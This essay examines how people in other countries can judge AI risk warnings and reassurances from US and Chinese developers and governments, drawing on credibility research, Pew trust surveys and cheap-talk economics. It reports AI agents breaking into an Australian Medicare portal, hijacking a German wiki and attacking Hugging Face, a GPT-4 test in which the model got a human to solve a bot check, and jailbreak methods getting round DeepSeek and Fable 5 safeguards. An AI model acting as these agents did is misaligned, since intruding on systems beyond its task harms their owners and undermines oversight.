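# Trust Across Borders in AI Risk Warnings from Governments and Developers

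## What AI risk warnings ask people in other countries to believe

An AI risk warning is a public statement that an artificial intelligence system is dangerous or may become so. Companies in the United States and China train most of the most capable systems, and many warnings come from those companies or from the two countries' security agencies. Most people in the world therefore hear about the danger from abroad, and few of them can check what they hear. They have the same difficulty with statements that a system is not dangerous, such as a company's announcement that its model did no harm. The term "risk claim" covers both warnings and these reassurances.

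### Four kinds of risk claim

How far an outsider can check a risk claim depends mostly on what the claim is about. Claims about harm that has already happened are usually the easiest to check, because the victim holds some of the evidence. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Five days later the agency's own cybersecurity staff confirmed that the security hole existed, so the agency did not have to rely on OpenAI's word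 for that. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records. This claim relied on the company's own review, though OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence.

People cannot check a harm they have not heard of. Another group of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and according to Fortune (2026), the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

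Anyone who can rerun the test can check a claim about the measured ability of a released model. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, reported on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. DeepSeek had published the model for download, so a laboratory in Brazil or Kenya with enough computing power could repeat the test if readers there suspected the American agency of bias against a Chinese rival. Repeating the test could confirm the 94% figure, but not whether that figure means the model is dangerous in practice.

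Many leading American models run only on their developers' servers, so outsiders can repeat a test only while they have access. Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the US government cut off global access to Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions by mid-July.

The developer of an unreleased model decides who may test it. Officials feared that attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in key computer systems, and European bodies at first had no way to check whether this was true. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who suggested that Anthropic might be limiting access to the best outside testers. Law thought Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record,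 while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". On 1 June Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU agency to get the model. Before ENISA had access, people in the EU could believe Anthropic, believe a tester Anthropic had approved, or suspend judgement.

Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to check. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Inspecting existing systems could not show whether that estimate is correct. Waiting could not either, because humanity would probably survive even if the estimate were correct. An outsider can still examine the reasoning, ask what the forecaster expects to happen sooner, and see whether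 it does.

One announcement often mixes several kinds of claim. Services Australia could verify the security flaw in its portal, and doing so gave it a reason to take OpenAI's email seriously. This was a much weaker reason to believe what the email said about patient records, and hardly any reason to believe what the company might forecast about AI in 2030.

### Who speaks, and what a foreign audience lacks

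The developers that train AI models usually have the most evidence, because they hold the unreleased systems and the records of what those systems did. Intelligence, signals and cyber-defence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency or China's Ministry of State Security, may know of attacks that no company has noticed, but they often cannot show how they know. Several governments also run AI safety institutes, which test models, often by arrangement with the developer. Scientists mostly argue from published research, and campaigners draw on all of these sources. The roles overlap. University scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023.

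Americans who doubt a developer have some ways to hold it to account. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 August a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law, and asked it to preserve all relevant documents. These officials enforce some of those laws. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, also pressed the company, objecting that the outside investigators it had let in were hand-picked, had six days of supervised access and did not see all of the models' output. Americans, too, can therefore end up with a partial view, but they have officials who can demand a fuller one, and they can vote those officials out if they don't.

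After the Medicare breach, a Senate inquiry asked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to appear in Canberra on 1 October. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither would attend. OpenAI said the invitation had come too late, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had asked for another date for the same reason. OpenAI did send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney on 6 October to appear before a different parliamentary committee, which had not asked for Altman. Kwon described new measures to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its first responses "fell short". OpenAI did engage with Australia,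 but it chose the witness and the committee. An Australian committee can invite an executive who lives in California but has no practical way to compel one to attend.

Lawsuits face a similar obstacle because most of the documents and staff are in another jurisdiction. Australians also don't vote for the US president or Congress, who oversee American developers and the American agencies that issue their own warnings.

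The European Union is a partial exception, because its market is large enough for it to write access into law, though that law can bind Anthropic and not the US government. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA in May 2026, reportedly because of short notice. A spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told reporters that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A member of Anthropic's technical staff answered the parliamentarians' questions in July. By then, IAPP reported, they had begun to question Europe's reliance on American AI, because US restrictions in June had required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models.

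People in a company's own country can rely partly on the threat of punishment, because a company that could face a subpoena has a reason to be careful about what it says. That reason is weaker when the company addresses people abroad, so they have to rely more on their own judgement of the source.

### What makes a source credible

Credibility is how far an audience thinks that a source both knows the truth and will tell it. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment, from the early Cold War. The researchers gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics, changing the name printed at the end but not the text. One topic was whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw that article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy,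 and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

The students learned the facts equally well from trusted and untrusted sources, but trusted sources changed their opinions more. Across the four topics, opinion shifted towards the article's view in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was not. On submarines, the net shift was 36% with Oppenheimer as the source and zero with *Pravda*.

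Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, as agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered some of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. If that holds for AI, a warning that people dismiss because of its source may become more persuasive later, whether it is true or false.

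Only 61 students, all at one American university, attended all three sessions of the experiment, and they read what a visiting lecturer gave them. Every version they read named a source, so the results cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name increased belief or *Pravda*'s reduced it. Later work supports the general finding, though the effect is modest. A meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, put the immediate effect of source credibility on attitudes at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations, varying with how much people already knew and how strong their views were.

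Oppenheimer presumably struck those students as both better informed and more honest than *Pravda*, and the experiment could not separate the two qualities. Researchers on persuasion have long distinguished expertise, the ability to know the truth about a topic, from trustworthiness, which concerns the motive to tell it. A source can have one without the other. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes focus groups on information about medicines in which some participants regarded drug companies as the official source, while others preferred government agencies and universities, which they thought impartial. An AI developer is in much the same position as a drug company, because it knows its product better than anyone else but also sells it.

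Perceived bias is a third component of credibility, alongside expertise and trustworthiness. The psychologists Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty argued in 2020 that it should be treated separately, because earlier research had either folded it into trustworthiness or left it out. An untrustworthy source might deceive on purpose, while a biased one sees the matter from a skewed perspective and may be completely sincere. Their research, which included an experiment where 169 undergraduates read an invented story about aid workers facing a decision, suggested that bias affects credibility in addition to the other two components. Wallace told Courthouse News that nearly everyone thinks grandparents are honest, but few believe a grandmother who calls her grandson the best soccer player around.

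When people doubt an AI warning, the usual defence is that the speaker is sincere, but even proof of sincerity answers only a charge of lying, not one of bias. A researcher who has spent ten years on catastrophic risk, among colleagues with the same worry, may report every result honestly and still read ambiguous ones as signs of danger. An engineer who has spent ten years building the product may lean the other way. A foreign audience may also suspect that nationality affects how an honest American official judges Chinese models, or how an honest Chinese official judges American ones.

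Such discounting can be rational rather than prejudiced. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* draws on research that treats testimony as probabilistic evidence, which a listener can use rationally by properly accounting for the source's characteristics. A listener goes wrong by discounting too much or too little.

### Calibrated trust and the two errors

Hovland and Weiss prepared two versions of the submarine article, one arguing that the submarine could be built and one arguing that it could not. Either version could appear under Oppenheimer's name, though at most one was right. In this kind of research, credibility means how believable an audience finds a speaker, so a highly credible speaker can still be mistaken.

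The philosopher Onora O'Neill bases her account of trust on the difference between a speaker's trustworthiness and a listener's trust. Polls measure only trust. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called the aim of having more trust "a stupid aim". She would rather people trusted the trustworthy more and everyone else less, which means judging whether a particular person is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. For example, she might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

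Calibrated trust rises and falls with the reliability of the source. If an agency's warnings about software flaws have been right seven times in ten, a calibrated listener who knows nothing else would give the next one about a 70% chance of being right, but would not apply that figure to the agency's views on human extinction. A campaign that raised the audience's estimate for the next software warning to 95% would increase trust but make the audience's beliefs less accurate.

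Listeners whose trust is miscalibrated may ignore true warnings or accept false ones. Accepting a false reassurance has the same effect as ignoring a true warning, because the listener misses a real danger. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of misplaced trust, in the investors who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and one of misplaced distrust, in the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles. Those parents made both errors about warnings, since they accepted a false warning about the vaccine and acted as if a true one about the disease did not matter.

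How sure a listener needs to be before acting on a warning depends on the harm of acting on a false one and of ignoring a true one. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability *p* that the warning is true exceeds *C*/*L*. Checking a server takes a few days of staff time, and a breach of health records could do many times more damage, so Services Australia had good reason to investigate OpenAI's email while still doubtful about OpenAI. A ban on all foreign AI models would cost far more, so it would need a much better-supported warning. Under this rule, people can act on a warning without pretending to believe it fully.

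These errors often harm people other than those who gave the warning. When a country ignores a true warning about an attack on hospitals, its patients suffer first, and connected systems elsewhere may be affected next. When it accepts a false one, its taxpayers fund the defences, its firms give up useful tools, and its public becomes more sceptical of the next true warning. The foreign developer or agency that gave the warning may lose some reputation in either case, but it may gain from a false warning that makes its product look powerful or its rival look dangerous. In a global catastrophe, the speaker's own country would also suffer if the warning were ignored, but a false alarm would still harm whichever countries had acted on it.

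## Finding out whom people in each country trust

Before a government or company sends a warning abroad, it can find out how people there regard it. The cheapest way is to read opinion surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions, and several of these now cover trust and AI. They are easy to misread, because a figure such as "37% trust the US" depends on which countries the pollster chose, what exactly it asked and how many people had no opinion.

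### Pew's survey of 25 countries

The most detailed of these surveys comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and a separate sample of 3,605 Americans in March. Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "none at all", or say they were not sure. Pew's headline figures combine "a lot" and "some".

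Across the 25 countries in Pew's survey, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the US and 27% China. Each median is the figure for the middle country in a ranking of all 25. Greece counts as much as India, and ten of the countries are European, so 37% is not the share of the world's people who trust the US.

The share of people who trusted the US ranged from 21% in France to 79% in Nigeria, with majorities also in Israel (70%), India (64%), Kenya (62%), South Korea (58%), Hungary (56%) and Indonesia (54%). In the other nine European countries, between 21% and 37% trusted the US. Trust in China ranged from 7% in Japan to 79% in Nigeria, with majorities only in Nigeria, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. Nigerians trusted the US and China equally, so the audience for a warning from one country has not necessarily sided with the other.

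Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. In 17 of the other 24 countries, more people trusted their own country than trusted the US, though in Israel and Brazil the difference was only a point or two. Unusually, fewer Greeks trusted Greece (22%) than trusted the US (37%) or China (34%).

Small differences between these figures are not meaningful, because the national samples outside the US averaged about 1,180 people, which gives a margin of error of at least three percentage points either way. Chance could easily explain the one-point gap in Kenya between the US (62%) and China (61%), but not the 38-point gap in Germany between the EU (71%) and the US (33%). Pew also interviewed nobody in China, so its figures don't show how people there, one of the most important audiences for American warnings, would respond to them.

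### Why the 2026 figures do not show a trend

Pew returned to the subject a year later in a survey of 37 countries, which Lippert (2026) presents in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). In the seven middle-income countries where Pew asked about trust, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the US and 34% for the EU.

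Compared with the 2025 medians, these numbers look like a reversal, with China up 16 points and the EU down 19. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, encourages that reading in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI in Pew's latest survey* (2026). The headline omits that the finding covers only 12 of the 37 countries and regions, though the article's summary includes this.

People trusted China more than the US or the EU in places including Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew did not survey any of these places in 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

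Recalculating the 2025 medians for a subset of the countries shows how much the choice of countries matters. Nine of the 25 countries were middle-income by the World Bank's classification: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. The middle row of this table gives the medians for those nine alone.

| Countries included | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
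| 2025, all 25 countries (Poushter and colleagues) | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| 2025, the nine middle-income countries (calculated from the same data) | 42% | 50% | 39% |
| 2026, seven middle-income countries (The News International) | 34% | 35% | 43% |

Leaving out the rich countries raises China's 2025 median by 12 points, three quarters of the apparent rise, without any change in opinion. For the US, the choice of countries has the opposite effect. Trust in the US seems to have barely moved if one compares the top and bottom rows, but to have fallen sharply if one compares the middle and bottom rows. Neither comparison is reliable, because the middle-income countries were mostly different ones each year. With only seven places, the median is also just the figure for the fourth, so swapping one country for another could shift it by many points.

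Trust in China may really have risen. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, told Euronews that views of China had become more favourable in many middle-income countries over the past year, and that this had probably influenced the answers about AI. Miner (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, reports that opinion of China has improved while opinion of the US has worsened, so that most of the countries Pew surveyed now prefer China. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a different poll, in which trust in both countries' leaders fell. Both findings can be right, because people can like a country more while trusting its leaders less. To measure a change in trust over AI, a pollster would have to ask the same question in the same countries in both years, and compare each country with itself.

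### What shapes the answers

Most people have never studied how the US or China regulates AI, and their trust in either country to do so follows their opinion of the country as a whole. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the US trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The same was true of China in Turkey (55% compared with 21%) and the EU in Poland (61% compared with 17%). Poushter and colleagues found this pattern for the US in every other country surveyed, and for China in all 25.

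The Kenyan answers suggest that people's trust in a country to regulate AI may have little to do with AI itself. Interviewers explained in one sentence what artificial intelligence is, then asked people how much they had heard about it. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing. Yet when asked about American regulation of AI, only 19% said they were not sure and 1% declined to answer. Even if all of those people were among the 49%, that still leaves 29% of Kenyan adults who rated how well the US would regulate a technology they had not heard of before the interview. They presumably relied on their opinion of the US.

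Trust over AI can rise or fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Schulman (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, reports that ratings of the US fell in a 36-country survey amid growing concern about its foreign policy and the health of its democracy, and that fewer people called it a reliable partner. As a result, people abroad may be more doubtful when American engineers find a dangerous flaw in a model, even though the engineers' work is no worse than before. Some of that doubt is reasonable, because a government that breaks its agreements gives people grounds to question its other statements, including those about AI. But disliking a president's manner or a war is a much weaker reason to doubt that a laboratory ran its tests properly.

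National figures also hide large political differences. Only 15% of Australians on the left trusted the US to regulate AI, compared with 53% on the right. That 38-point gap is wider than the one between Australia as a whole (30%) and Kenya (62%). Trust in the EU was higher on the left, at 85% of the Dutch left and 61% of the Dutch right. In Germany, 43% of people who favoured the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU, compared with 78% of everyone else. An American agency that planned for the Australian public as a whole would overlook how much trust differs between left and right.

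Trust in AI regulators also varies with people's feelings about AI. In 19 countries, those who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust the US to regulate it. In Brazil, 58% of the excited trusted the US, compared with 30% of the concerned. Views of the EU, China and people's own governments generally followed the same pattern. The people most willing to trust a regulator thus tend to be those who worry least about AI, and a warning is meant to make them worry more. They might accept it because they trust its source, or resist it because they are enthusiastic about AI. The most worried people need less persuading that AI is dangerous, but they may doubt that any government can control it, and so may ignore official advice on what to do.

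### Companies and their models

Pew's international question covers governments and the EU but not companies, which give many of the warnings. People appear to start with little trust in companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust the makers of AI even less than they trust AI.

American developers face similar doubts at home. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in which 59% did not trust companies to handle AI responsibly, and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it. About half used chatbots, so some people evidently use products from companies they distrust.

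The 67% is hard to compare even with an earlier survey by the same organisation in the same country. In March 2025, 47% of Americans told Pew that they had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI. The 20-point difference may reflect a change in opinion, a difference in wording, or both. Pew's 2025 question asked about "the United States", whereas a question about "the government" may bring to mind a particular administration or Congress, which many people like less than their country. Without two surveys that use identical wording, nobody can say how much opinion has changed.

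A June 2026 poll by the London-based consultancy Public First asked about AI models instead of regulators. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports that many respondents thought Chinese models were ahead of American ones. Yet China did not rank first for trust, according to The Next Web. It drew both strong trust and strong distrust, a division that a single average would hide. Outside the US, 19% of respondents said they did not trust an American model.

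That 19% is far below the median of 48% in Pew's 2025 survey who did not trust the US to regulate AI. The two polls asked different questions in different years, so the exact gap means little, but its size suggests that many people will use an American product without trusting the US to regulate it. The different questions also explain why the South China Morning Post reported in June that China "trails in trust" while CGTN reported in September that China leads. One headline was about models and the other was about regulation.

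Polls also disagree about the general mood. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries surveyed by Gallup, an American polling company, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In Pew's 37-country survey that year, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited and 41% felt both equally, while far fewer were mainly excited. Someone who chose Pew's answer "equally concerned and excited" could also truthfully tell another pollster that AI gives them positive feelings. Developers who want to look popular and campaigners who want to show public alarm can therefore both cite accurate figures, from Gallup and Pew respectively.

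### Trust to regulate is not belief in a warning

None of the survey questions above presents a warning, so the answers don't show whether people would believe one. Suppose a woman in Lyon thinks the American government lets its AI companies do as they please. She would tell Pew that she doesn't trust the US to regulate AI, but she might readily believe an American official who said an American model was dangerous, because it would confirm what she already thought. A man in Lahore might trust China to regulate AI because its government can give companies orders, but doubt that it would admit to an accident.

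Regulating AI well takes technical skill, decent intentions and power over companies, while giving credible warnings takes knowledge and honesty but no power over anyone. Trust in a government's ability to regulate AI and trust in its warnings overlap, since people who think a government incompetent or dishonest will trust it less on both counts. How closely the two are related is unknown and may differ from country to country.

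The surveys also measure trust in something much broader than the typical source of a warning. When Pew's interviewers say "the United States", one person may think of the president, another of Silicon Valley and a third of American universities. A warning comes from a particular body, such as the National Security Agency, and concerns a particular danger. As with O'Neill's schoolteacher, people may trust that agency on one matter, such as a flaw in encryption, but not on another. Surveys of trust in scientists and other kinds of spokesperson are more specific, but they usually don't name the danger either.

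Trust in a brand is an even weaker guide to whether people believe a warning. Someone who says they distrust an American model may be worried that it will leak their data or get facts wrong. If its developer then announced that the model could help people break into hospital computers, that person might well believe the announcement and distrust the product even more. To measure belief directly, researchers need a survey experiment in which they show people a warning and vary who appears to be giving it.

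### Non-answers, answer scales and online samples

Even for what they do measure, the percentages need some adjustment before anyone compares countries. The share of people who are "not sure" varies a great deal. In 2025, 47% of people in France trusted the EU to regulate AI and 43% did so in Japan, which seems to put the French slightly ahead. But 37% of the Japanese were not sure, against 7% of the French. Only 21% of the Japanese distrusted the EU, compared with 46% of the French. Leaving out everyone without an opinion gives

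trust among those with an opinion = trust ÷ (trust + distrust),

which is 67% for Japan and 51% for France. The adjusted figure answers a different question from the raw one, and a communicator needs both. Opinion in Japan was favourable but much of the public had not formed one, while the French had mostly made up their minds and were evenly split.

People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. When asked about the US, 47% of Nigerians and 4% of Japanese respondents chose "a lot of trust". Some of that gap may reflect a habit of giving strong or agreeable answers. The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2004 with a question about how much say people had in government. Respondents in China rated their own influence higher than respondents in Mexico did. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same fictional people on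 the same scale. After they used those ratings to correct for differences in how each country used the scale, Mexico ranked higher than China. Pew's trust question has no such correction.

The interview method may add to the effect, because some people answer more politely to a stranger at the door than on a screen. Pew interviewed face to face in ten of the 25 countries, including the four with the most trust in the US (Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya). Turkey and Mexico were also among the ten, but only 23% and 24% of people there trusted the US, so politeness cannot be the whole explanation. Nigerians also didn't rate every country highly, since 79% trusted the US but only 46% trusted Nigeria. It is safer to compare how people in one country rate several governments, because any habits in how they answer will affect all the ratings.

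Another weakness of online polls is that they probably exaggerate trust, most of all in countries where many people are seldom online. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly tend to know more about AI and to be more excited about it, and excited people tend to trust regulators more. Commercial polls across many countries usually rely on volunteers who sign up to answer surveys online. Weighting by age and sex helps, but it cannot supply the views of people the pollster never reached. Pew instead recruits its American panel from a random sample of home addresses, though so many people decline at some stage that the overall response rate is about 3%.

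### Reading the figures for Kenya and Germany

Suppose an American government agency discovers in December 2026 that a popular AI model helps attackers break into hospital computers. The agency wants hospitals in Nairobi and Berlin to act, so it starts by looking at Pew's 2025 figures.

| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Kenya: trust / distrust / not sure | Germany: trust / distrust / not sure |
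|---|---|---|
| United States | 62% / 18% / 19% | 33% / 56% / 11% |
| China | 61% / 19% / 19% | 23% / 65% / 12% |
| European Union | 58% / 19% / 22% | 71% / 21% / 8% |
| Own country | 54% / 28% / 18% | 70% / 20% / 10% |

Kenyans and Germans were about equally worried about AI. In Kenya, 31% were more concerned than excited and 17% were more excited than concerned, compared with 29% and 17% in Germany. The agency therefore has no reason to assume that one country needs more alarm and the other more reassurance. The two publics differ in whom they trust and in how much they had heard about AI. In Germany, 51% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya.

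The agency can infer that its nationality is likely to be a handicap in Germany. More than twice as many Germans trusted the EU as trusted the US, a gap far too large for sampling error or survey-answering habits to explain. The handicap is smaller on the right, but even there only 41% trusted the US. The agency would be sensible to find out whether a German or European body could examine the evidence early and report what it found. However, the agency cannot infer that Germans would reject its warning, because a hospital's security staff can test their own systems for the flaw and confirm a correct warning even if they distrust its source.

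In Kenya, the American, Chinese and European scores are within four points of each other, so there is no reason to expect an American warning to do better or worse than the other two. Kenya's own government scored slightly lower and drew more distrust, so the agency should not assume that a local official would be more persuasive. Nor should it infer that 62% of Kenyans would believe its warning. Nearly half the people Pew interviewed there had never heard of AI, and a favorable general opinion of the US may count for little when acting on a specific claim would cost a hospital money.

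Pew did not set out to interview hospital managers in either country, though they have to decide what to do. They are better informed than most of the public and face the consequences of a false alarm, so the agency would learn more by asking twenty of them than by studying the national percentages further.

The figures also don't show who deserves to be believed. Kenyans' trust in the US may be too high or Germans' too low, and finding out would require a record of which American warnings proved correct. If Kenyans are more willing to believe the agency, its mistakes would also spread more easily there, so there is reason to check the evidence more carefully before sending it to Nairobi.

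Pew finished this fieldwork in April 2025. Since then, ratings of the US have fallen in many countries, an OpenAI agent has broken into an Australian government portal, and the US government has temporarily blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. The agency would need to conduct new interviews in both countries before relying on either column of the table.

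## Judging warnings from companies that sell the technology

OpenAI and Anthropic make money from the systems they warn about, which gives readers in any country a reason to doubt their warnings. Critics in Europe and North America argue that the warnings help the companies make more money. A reader in Nairobi or Berlin has to decide how much to discount a warning because of the profit motive, usually without seeing the evidence for the warning.

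### What a developer can gain from a warning

Warnings about the dangers of AI can also advertise it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors who pay record sums for AI companies expect record-breaking technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Business customers who hear this may also conclude that the machine can handle routine work such as email. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, was writing in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the people describing it may not intend to advertise. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, is harsher, arguing that stories of rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors while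 the companies themselves do more harm to the environment.

Quanta Magazine (2026) makes a narrower complaint about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. Developers publish these voluntarily, though they look like compulsory safety labels. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 described how the model got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. According to Quanta Magazine, the card left out the testers' prompts and interventions, and public figures such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated the story in much the same form. This criticism is more useful than a general complaint about motive because readers can check it by comparing the card with what the testers did.

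A warning may also lead to rules that hurt the speaker's rivals more than the speaker. The Nation accused Sam Altman of OpenAI of proposing a system in which only companies with enough money to invest in safety could develop AI. Suppose that complying with such a rule costs $10 million a year. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. The rule would protect OpenAI from small American firms and from any small developer backed by another country that wants to depend less on OpenAI.

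Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the main benefit to AI companies of warning about extinction is political. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decision-making. He recounts that in 1953 American cigarette companies decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and implies that only the makers of AI can control the technology. As evidence, he notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed one. He adds that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning that September, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within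 months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

That sequence does not show that the warning caused the weakening. The EU still adopted the AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the warnings were about. If developers hoped that talk of extinction would spare them regulation, it partly backfired.

### Why the motive does not settle the question

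If warnings of catastrophe were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies would presumably give them often. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* tested this in December 2024 by collecting their statements. Elon Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company who had explicitly said that AI could cause human extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven.

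A critic could reply that Nvidia sells chips and Amazon rents out computers, so neither needs customers to think that a particular model is frighteningly clever, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic might still gain from fear. Obsolete's better evidence about OpenAI is the change in Altman's statements. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By November 2023, with far more money at stake, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay did not mention extinction. This is what one would expect if talk of extinction put investors off. Since then, Anthropic employees have warned of extinction in the months before the company's share sale, so the pattern may not hold for every company or every year.

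Warnings can also encourage governments to pass laws that the speaker's company will have to obey. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on developers, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition counts against the idea that these companies wanted strict regulation, though each may have wanted a law that suited it better.

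A warning may be true even if the speaker certainly gains from it. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof leaks may get a job out of it, but the roof may still leak. If she can't check the roof herself, she should ask how often this roofer reports leaks in sound roofs. Similarly, asking how often a developer warns of danger when there is none is more useful than arguing about whether the company is sincere.

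Companies can profit as much from reassuring people as from warning them. In June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its two most capable models, the company argued that there was little danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the government's concern as a narrow way around the safeguards on the publicly available Fable 5. According to the company, the method had turned up only minor software flaws that were already known, and rival models could find them without a workaround. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release the hacking abilities of its restricted Mythos model to everyone.

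Both statements may be true, since Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block most of those hacking uses. But Anthropic stressed the danger when explaining why customers had to wait, and safety after losing a product that it said hundreds of millions of people were using. Anyone who discounts the first statement because of the company's motive has the same reason to discount the second.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and statements against interest

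Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no expense or penalty for making it, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from such statements. In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows what the sender wants and takes that into account.

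Their standard mathematical example also applies to AI. Suppose the danger *x* of a new model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows it. The public wants precautions at level *x*, while the developer wants them at *x* + *b*, where *b* is its bias towards alarm. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the level it wants and the level it gets.

The developer cannot convey an exact figure. If people took its numbers at face value, it would exaggerate, people would learn to discount its numbers, and it would exaggerate more. With a bias of *b* = 0.1, it can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The public responds to a reassurance with precautions of 0.15 and to a warning with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.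 Below 0.3 it does better by reassuring, and above 0.3 by warning, so it never gains by misleading the public about which side of 0.3 the danger falls on. With a bias of 0.02 it can convey up to five grades of danger, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it can convey nothing.

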